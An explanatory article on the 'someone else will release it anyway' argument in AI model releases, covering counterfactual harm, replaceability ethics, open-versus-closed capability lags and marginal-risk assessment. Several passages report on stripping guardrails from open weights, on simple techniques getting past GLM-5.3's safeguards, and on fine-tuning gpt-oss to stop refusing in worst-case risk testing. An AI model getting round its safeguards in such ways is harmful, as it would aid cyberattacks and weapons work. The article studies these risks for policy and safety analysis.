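# "Someone else will release it anyway" as an argument in AI model release decisions

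## What the argument claims and when it is valid

"Someone else will release it anyway" is an argument AI developers use when deciding whether to release a powerful model. They reason that withholding it would change nothing because a competitor will soon release one as good. The argument is older than AI. Arms exporters use it to defend sales to brutal governments, and moral philosophers have criticized it since the 1970s. In AI it goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its text generator, GPT-2. By 2026 it had become part of a dispute over US national policy, as Chinese companies gave away models that came close to the best American ones.

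A developer can keep a newly trained model for its own staff. It can instead restrict the release, either by giving access to a few vetted organisations or by staging it, with smaller or limited versions coming out first. It can sell access to a closed model, which customers use only through the developer's own service, so that the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

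A developer can reverse all of these choices except the last. Once people have downloaded the weights, there is no "kill switch" (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and users can often remove the guardrails against hacking or weapons work. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and many other companies also signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

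On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. A developer could not have obeyed such an order for an open-weight model.

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. If this developer holds the model back, another will make a comparable one available.
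2. The substitute will come soon, and on terms that allow the same harms.
3. Holding back will not alter what the others do.
4. So a release adds little harm to what would have happened anyway.
5. A developer answers only for the harm that its release adds.
6. So the harm gives the developer little reason to hold back.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Most of the premises are factual, but the one about what a developer is responsible for is moral, and several philosophers reject it while accepting all the factual ones.

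### Four forms of the argument

In its simplest form, the argument is that a comparable model is already out. Anthropic used it against the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that the government seemed to be worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that the abilities shown were "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders can check such a claim by giving both models the same task. But a match on one task (here, finding a few software flaws) doesn't show what else the newer model can do. It also doesn't settle the terms of release. Anthropic wanted to keep its model on sale, which, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* pointed out, differs from publishing a file that anyone can copy forever.

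When no equally capable model exists yet, the argument depends on a forecast that someone else will release one. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that if Western countries stopped releasing open models, "another power will happily do this". He added that countless countries were rich enough to train models of that generation.

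Other advocates say that the weights will get out whatever the developer decides. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this part of his case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a July 2024 letter that accompanied the open-weight model Llama 3.1. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are in no position to stop a theft. He concluded that closing American models would leave the best ones with a few large companies and hostile states, while startups and universities went without. Even if he is right about espionage, a government that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and criminals would then gain nothing, whereas publication would give them access. The premise fits a public leak much better, because anyone could then get the weights.

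Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a slower kind of leak. The Next Web reported that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable. Distillation requires the stronger model's outputs, so it threatens developers that sell access to their models but poses very little risk to those that only use them internally.

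The last form of the argument is "better us than a rival". Zuckerberg's letter also presented a strong open ecosystem as the best way for the United States and its allies to keep their lead. In early 2025, with DeepSeek in the news, he told investors that one open-source standard would prevail globally and that "it's important that it's an American standard" (quoted in Interconnects). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on encouraging open-weight AI. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that whoever supplies the models on which others build can shape the norms and incentives of the whole ecosystem. It reported that 80% of open-source developers use Chinese tools.

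Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its debut set off the industry letter, and the administration was weighing action such as sanctions against Chinese labs. In August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay along with a family of small open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, quotes him as opposing restrictions on foreign models and wanting American ones "to be the best globally". By October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* had proposed that Congress let the leading labs cooperate on security without antitrust liability, provided they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations.

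This last form conflicts with the other three. The claims that a comparable model is already out, on its way, or bound to leak depend on developers being interchangeable, while the claim that an American model is better for the world than a Chinese one depends on their being different. Lambert makes both kinds of claim in one paragraph, writing that open models will exist regardless and that the battle is over who makes the most popular ones. Zuckerberg has also at times treated Meta's choices as consequential. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Such care makes little sense if another developer will soon release an equivalent model.

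An advocate can hold both views by applying them to different effects. Perhaps criminals will do the same damage with whichever open model is available, while influence, built-in values and hidden flaws depend on the maker. Some evidence suggests that the maker matters. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, although Lambert, writing in early 2025, saw no evidence of deliberate sabotage. The advocate must then show that an American release would displace the Chinese models, which is much harder because the Chinese weights stay online. A company looking for a trustworthy supplier may switch to the American model, but someone who wants weak guardrails will pick whichever model has the weakest. Hedlin, who warns that China may spread more dangerous models to malicious actors everywhere, relies partly on another mechanism,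 in which American labs would invent guardrails that users cannot easily remove, then share the methods, even with China. That would help if it worked, but the labs could share the methods without publishing a frontier model (one at or near the highest existing capability).

Publishing a model also gives it to rivals. Zuckerberg's answer in 2024 was that governments with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied in Time that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama for their own purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with the "better us" camp that it matters who is ahead, but draws a different conclusion. He wrote in a July 2026 post for Anthropic that he most fears an authoritarian government having the strongest model, and that whether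 anyone publishes the weights is "irrelevant" to that danger. He would withhold chips from China and test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

### The counterfactual calculation

All four forms appeal to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the developer not released the model. The standard way to measure an act's effect is to take the world in which someone acts and subtract the world in which they don't. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, a post from the effective altruism movement, calls this "the God view", since nobody can observe both worlds. For a release it gives:

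harm caused by releasing = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm a year for two years, or 200 units in total. If the developer withholds it, there is an 80% chance that an equal model appears after six months and does 150 units of harm in the remaining year and a half, and a 20% chance that none appears. The expected harm without the release is 80% of 150, or 120 units. Releasing the model therefore adds 80 units of expected harm, which is 40% of the 200.

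So the argument is worth something here. It takes 60% off the bill and leaves 40% standing. How much it takes off depends on three things, as a few variations show:

| Substitute | Harm without the release | Harm that releasing adds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely, after six months, equal | 120 | 80 (40%) |
| 80% likely, immediate, equal | 160 | 40 (20%) |
| Certain, after six months, equal | 150 | 50 (25%) |
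| 80% likely, after six months, half as harmful | 60 | 140 (70%) |
| Certain, immediate, equal | 200 | 0 |

Let T be the period under consideration, L the release lag (the time until others offer a comparable model on similar terms), p the probability that they do, and q the harm their model does relative to the original. The share of the harm that a release adds is 1 − p × q × (1 − L/T). If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, this share is zero only when the substitute is certain to appear (p = 1), appears immediately (L = 0) and is equally harmful (q = 1).

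The half-as-harmful case is realistic. If a developer publishes weights and the only likely rival is a closed model with working safeguards, the rival is a substitute for the useful abilities but a weak one for the dangerous uses. The length of the period also matters. Over four years, the share of harm that the release adds in the original example falls from 40% to 30%, but the added harm rises from 80 units to 120, because the one-in-five chance that nobody else builds the model now covers more years. A developer that withholds its weights can still release them later if a substitute appears, but one that has published them cannot take them back.

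The example simplifies in the argument's favour by assuming that a rival's model does no further damage once the first one is released, and that the rival's plans don't depend on what the developer does.

The same discount applies to benefits. If a substitute would have served the same users, a release that adds 40% of the harm also adds only 40% of the good. Suppose the model in the example does 140 units of good and 200 of harm over the two years. Releasing it then adds 56 units of good and 80 of harm, a net loss of 24 units instead of 60. An equal discount makes a net loss smaller but cannot turn it into a net gain. That can happen only if the substitute would have produced a larger share of the harm than of the good.

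The same reasoning can also reduce the benefits credited to a release. The signatories of the industry letter praise open weights for cheap access, competition and customers' control over their own data. Chinese open-weight models already provide much of this, so by the signatories' own reasoning an American release can claim credit only for what those models lack. The reduction doesn't apply to the developer's own benefit, because if the developer stays out of the market, the revenue and users go to somebody else. This gives a company a strong reason to find the argument convincing.

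### Replaceability in moral philosophy

Philosophers use "replaceability" to mean the degree to which an outcome would have come about through someone else, and the fullest discussion of it concerns careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next applicant would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. Likewise, an engineer at a petrochemical company does no extra damage to the climate if her replacement would have caused as many emissions, and MacAskill argues that taking such a job to give the salary away can be the better choice. He counts the arms industry among these "morally controversial" careers. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have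 and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews.

The argument works in Schindler's case because there was only one manager's position and he held it. The arms trade seems similar, since an exporter who says that another country will fill the order is often right that the buyer wants a certain number of rifles and will get them somewhere, perhaps later or at a higher price. But there is no fixed number of model releases. A second open-weight model can be available alongside the first, so the "better us" developer does not keep anyone else from releasing a model by releasing its own.

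Even for careers, 80,000 Hours, which popularised the idea, later withdrew much of it. The careers advice charity, which MacAskill helped to found, had at times used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented the matter too simply. Its main correction was that replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. Even if the impact is halved, a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. Sometimes an employer finds no substitute at all. Todd (2012) had already argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one refusal sets off a chain of replacements, so comparing a person only with the next in line leaves out part of the effect.

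The classic essay on the subject is Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover defends the consequentialist view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and he accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he argues that people are too quick to believe their own acts make no difference. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates (summarised in Pomona College's *Making No Difference*, 2021). No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet each loses a lunch of a hundred beans. Under Glover's "Principle of Divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. The principle fits releases whose small effects add up, such as a series of models that each make fraud slightly cheaper, but not cases where a single open model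 is enough to do all the damage.

Derek Parfit discussed that harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. One of his examples supports the counterfactual formula. Three other people and I can rescue a hundred trapped miners, but a fifth person could take my place, and I could save ten people elsewhere. If I credit myself with saving a quarter of the miners, I will stay, and the ten others will die needlessly. But Parfit also thought it a mistake to consider only single acts. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two labs that publish equally dangerous weights in the same week are in the gunmen's position, since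 each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because of the other's.

Other objections accept the counterfactual in full and don't rely on sets. In a 1973 example from Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a post in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the post and push the research further. Subtracting what would happen anyway implies that George should accept. Williams thinks this leaves out George's integrity, because his deepest commitments are his own and he cannot treat them as one more quantity to weigh against what other people will do. MacAskill replies that integrity counts only where a person has such a commitment and it doesn't rest on a mistake. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism but worked in a capitalist firm to pay for Marx's research,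 and who seems to MacAskill to have shown high integrity. A lab that has never promised caution can use this reply more easily than one that has built its reputation on caution.

The objection from complicity concerns the victim. 80,000 Hours notes that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot that person just beforehand. MacAskill's best answer covers cases in which nobody ends up worse off than they would have been, and he admits that in many cases the act changes who gets hurt. Model releases usually do change who gets hurt. A fraudster who gets a model in January robs people who might never have been robbed if it had come out in July, and the fact that somebody would have been robbed anyway does not answer their complaint.

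A consequentialist can answer that a refusal which saves no one comforts only the person refusing. But Glover himself wrote that such acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also worried that if people generally believed harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference, they would excuse terrible behaviour by arguing badly that it made no difference. One solution he considered was to keep the doctrine to a few people who could apply it properly. AI developers can hardly do that, because they defend their releases publicly, in open letters and on earnings calls.

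## How soon another developer releases a comparable model

In the philosophers' examples, the substitute, such as the zealous chemist or the second gunman, is already waiting, but an AI developer has to forecast when someone else will release a comparable model. The main evidence is how long earlier comparable models took to appear. Most measurements of this lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Because the best open-weight models now come from China, the same figures are often also used to estimate how far China trails the United States.

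### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare dates. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets score thresholds on each benchmark (a standard test for AI models), mostly five percentage points apart. When an open model first crosses a threshold, the lag is the number of months since a closed model first did so. Not every model has a score on every benchmark, so someone has to judge whether the first model recorded as crossing a threshold was really the first.

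yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied date matching to an index that merges several hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, scored 51, matching a GPT-5.4 that was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was already at 60, and the index couldn't show how long an open-weight developer would need to get there.

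A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how long others will take to match it. Date matching averages the past delays between closed and open models crossing the same threshold, so it leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed yet. When closed developers have just made an unusually large leap, the average can badly understate how long the others will take to follow.

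Epoch AI, a research group, combines many more benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, used the index to estimate a three-month lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used it to estimate a four-month lag for models since January 2026. Epoch's 2024 range of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, is now out of date. Estimates for any single model are still very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and GPT-5.4 (156, March 2026), so K2.6 could have been eight months behind or six weeks behind.

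The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compares models using item response theory, a method from school exams. Treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's reported scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

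CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some are not public. On a public test of fixing software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, and some public tests have become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. For example, both models scored above 90% in the mathematics contests.

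The estimated lag can depend heavily on the choice of test, as it does for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which would make its lag zero or less. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a week later, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

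A single figure for "the lag" is of little use, and a developer worried about hacking should look at estimates for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate matches for the model's general and cyber ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a cyber version of Epoch's index to place GLM-5.3, the successor Z.ai announced in August.

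| Ability | Open-weight models | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best since January 2026 | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months |
| General | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

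UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, but the institute warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains closed models made in April 2026.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI tested how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether the answers were correct. A developer who says a rival will soon match its model's abilities in biology is therefore mostly extrapolating from other fields.

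### From Llama to DeepSeek-R1

The premise holds only if another developer can build a comparable model and is willing to publish it. Others replicated GPT-2 within months in 2019, but training costs then rose steeply, and for some years hardly any company was both able and willing, until Meta began releasing its LLaMA models in 2023. Meta offered the first one to approved researchers that February, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. In July, Meta published Llama 2 itself. Llama 3.1 followed a year later, about sixteen months after GPT-4, and was competitive with the leading closed models of the GPT-4 class.

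A forecast that relies on one company's policy can be wrong, though. Edwards and Emberson list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. The claim that someone else would release a comparable model still held, because Chinese companies were by then publishing better open-weight models than any Meta had published.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Jack Clark, who had helped OpenAI withhold GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, that most people had missed the important part of DeepSeek's paper, which was how it turned ordinary open models into reasoning models. DeepSeek had used R1 to compile 800,000 samples, including questions, answers and the reasoning in between, and had then trained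 Meta's Llama and other open models on them. Two of the resulting models came close to OpenAI's o1-mini at competitive programming and beat it on a mathematics test.

OpenAI had made this kind of copying harder by hiding its models' written reasoning, but anyone could download R1 and generate as many samples as they liked. Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot" and that AI capabilities had taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

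Clark's argument is narrower than the issue's title, which calls AI proliferation "guaranteed". The recipe only works on a base model that is already strong, and training one still takes a lot of computing power. Later in 2025 Clark estimated that DeepSeek trailed the American labs by six to eight months. Amodei had said in January that V3, the model underneath R1, performed like American models seven to ten months older. Both men work for a competitor of DeepSeek's, but CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro, a year later, is in the same range. This lag is consistent with Clark's first reaction, because the American labs kept improving their models even though what R1 made public can't be withdrawn.

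### Does the substitute depend on the leader?

The counterfactual formula needs the lag that would occur if the developer held its model back, but almost all of these measurements come from cases where the leading developers released theirs. A release shows followers that such a model is possible and may come with a paper explaining how to make one. Followers can also build on the weights if the model is open, as DeepSeek did with Llama, or distil its outputs if it isn't.

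If releases shorten the lag, a developer who cites a short lag to justify a release is partly citing the effect of releases like its own. Suppose another developer is certain to release an equally harmful model, after five months if the leader releases its model and after twelve if it doesn't. Over two years, the leader's release adds twelve months of harm, or half the total, but an estimate based on the observed five-month lag would put its share at only about a fifth.

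Distillation is the most disputed of these routes. In Anthropic's post of July 2026, Amodei wrote that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. In his view, it can bring them "to within a few months of the US frontier" but not let them match or pass it. He asked for policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, as well as chip controls and testing, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

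Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's business, and critics had already accused the company of wanting to shut out cheaper competitors, so its claims are worth checking against other sources. A joint report in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party supported its central claim. The report found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and it cited federal investigations of proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so closing the fraudulent accounts would not cut off the whole supply.

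The industry letter's signatories agree with Amodei that distillation calls for targeted legal and commercial measures. They disagree with him about open weights, which they think make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thinks open weights are at least as likely to do the opposite, especially in biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than making a virus might.

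A better reply to the dependence argument is that the followers also do work of their own. DeepSeek published its own training method with R1. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Distillation may pass on some skills better than others, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason for K3's poor results at exploits.

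Nobody has measured how long the lag would be without distillation, but there may soon be some evidence. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as Chinese labs contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If it does, the Chinese labs' speed will have depended partly on what American companies and officials let them have, although it would be hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of chips.

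### Claude Mythos Preview

The case of Claude Mythos Preview tests the premise more directly. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn software flaws into working exploits and combine these into complete attacks. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

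The first rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview came about two weeks after it, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on April 23. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview (70.5% against 65.6%) but did worse at building exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). CAISI had switched off some of both models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so OpenAI's ordinary customers would have got less help than these scores suggest. In June Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed UK AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

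Open-weight developers took longer. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported in July that GLM-5.2 was roughly comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws. But finding flaws was not Anthropic's chief worry, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at only 21.4% on building exploits. Kimi K3 did somewhat better in July and completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August for selected security partners and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its score for building exploits as 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though the two testers' set-ups may differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced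 cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, an open-weight model caught up in a little under five months. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold "by all measures". Lee and Barry's index suggests otherwise, because a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two findings can both be right, because the index covers more than building exploits.

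A prediction in April that a comparable model was coming would have proved right within weeks for closed models. But the argument holds only if the substitute is also released on terms that allow the same harms, and that took nearly five months. Anthropic's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

The case is weaker evidence on whether followers depend on leaders' releases. Outsiders could not distil Mythos Preview because they had no access to it. But by August GPT-5.5 had been on sale for four months, and Fable 5 had come out in June. Z.ai may or may not have learned from either model. Measuring how long a follower needs when no leader releases anything would have required all the leaders to hold back at the same time.

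### Many developers and the unilateralist's curse

Other companies besides Z.ai might have published such a model. If each of N developers able to release one does so independently with probability q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 20%, that chance is 67% for five developers and 89% for ten, so the premise can hold even if nearly every developer is cautious. N has also been growing. In its November 2025 evaluation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted an increasing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier.

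The formula doesn't predict when a release will happen, however, and N is smallest when a new ability first appears, which is when the decision matters most. In early April 2026, perhaps one or two companies could have released anything like Mythos Preview. Developers also don't decide independently, because they read the same test results and watch one another. If five of them always decided alike, the chance that at least one would release would stay at 20%. Even if they did decide independently, one developer ruling out a release would lower that chance from 67% to 59% with five developers, and from 89% to 87% with ten.

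Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the group think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. Everyone in the group means well, and each has honestly estimated whether publishing would do more good than harm. Since any of them can act alone, the most optimistic scientist determines whether the discovery gets out, and that scientist's estimate is likely to be too optimistic. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows.

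They advise members to defer to the group's judgement. Members should share their reasons if they can. Otherwise, each should act only if the group would probably favour it, for instance by a majority. This can make a harmful release much less likely. Suppose a model would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance of a release is about 67% if each acts on its own judgement and about 6% if they follow the majority.

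A developer who releases a model because someone else would is predicting the unilateralist's curse, in which one developer goes ahead even though most others think it shouldn't, and may well be the one who makes that prediction come true. But the advice for avoiding the curse assumes that all developers want the common good and differ only in their estimates of whether a release would serve it. A company also gains money and users from a release, so it can benefit even when it knows its estimate is the outlier.

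It is also unclear which group a developer should defer to. The companies that signed the industry letter would favour publishing very many models. Yet OpenAI, which signed it, requires organisations to register before using its most capable models to build exploits, as does Anthropic. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks.

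## How much risk one more release adds

A developer can also defend a release without predicting what others will release, by pointing to what people already have. If criminals can do the same damage with existing models, search engines and ordinary software, one more model adds little risk. The risk it adds beyond existing models and tools is called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel of experts, found a high-level consensus that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk. People who agree on this method still disagree about how much risk a given model adds.

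### Six steps

The best-known version of the method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security. One of their two worked examples is sexual images made without the subject's consent:

1. **Threat.** Say who would do what, and how. Here, individuals and online groups make fake images of public figures or people they know.
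2. **Existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools for this, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images.
3. **Existing defences.** Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates the removals.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Users can tune open image models to depict a particular person, which takes much less skill than Photoshop, and there were already documented victims.
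5. **Difficulty of defending against it.** The models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading, but authorities can go after versions built for this purpose.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Even if later models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. In their other example, automated searches for software flaws, they thought the added risk was low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. One of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it is much harder to justify now because an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits on its own.

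Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study, for example, showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. They pointed out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A missing measurement also doesn't show that the added risk is small.

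Later work has filled the gap only in part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that Z.ai wrote with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, found that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. One difficulty is that developers would need a shared baseline to make their results comparable, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

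### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack is 1% with web search, 2% with a closed model that usually refuses to help, and 4% with the best existing open-weight model. A new open-weight model raises the chance to 5%. That is an increase of four percentage points over web search, three over the closed model, and one over the existing open-weight model, so a developer who wants to report a small increase will choose the last comparison.

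For someone deciding today whether to publish a model, the right baseline is a world with the open-weight models already released, because those weights will stay online whatever happens. But this baseline can't be used to measure how much harm open-weight models do as a group. That requires a comparison with a world without them, and Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines of this kind.

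Comparisons with web search and textbooks can also mislead if they ignore how many people will use each source. A model that teaches the same virology as universities can still add risk by teaching it to more people. Suppose that each person who learned it had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic would be about 1% if ten thousand people learned it, and nearly 100% if ten million did.

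A closed model is a poor substitute for downloadable weights, even if the two score the same, because its developer keeps control of it and can fix a weakness for every user at once. Most people who download weights don't need to know how to remove the safeguards, because a professional team can strip them and republish the model, as Tse and colleagues note. Hosting sites can remove these copies, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this mainly stops casual users. Attackers may also be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, so a release can make the closed models in the baseline less safe.

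The weaker a closed model's safeguards are, the less extra risk an open release adds. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work. A company often can't tell whether a customer who asks for help finding software flaws wants to fix them or exploit them.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss decision

The most detailed example is OpenAI's release in August 2025 of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before publishing them, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model until it almost never refused,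 without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

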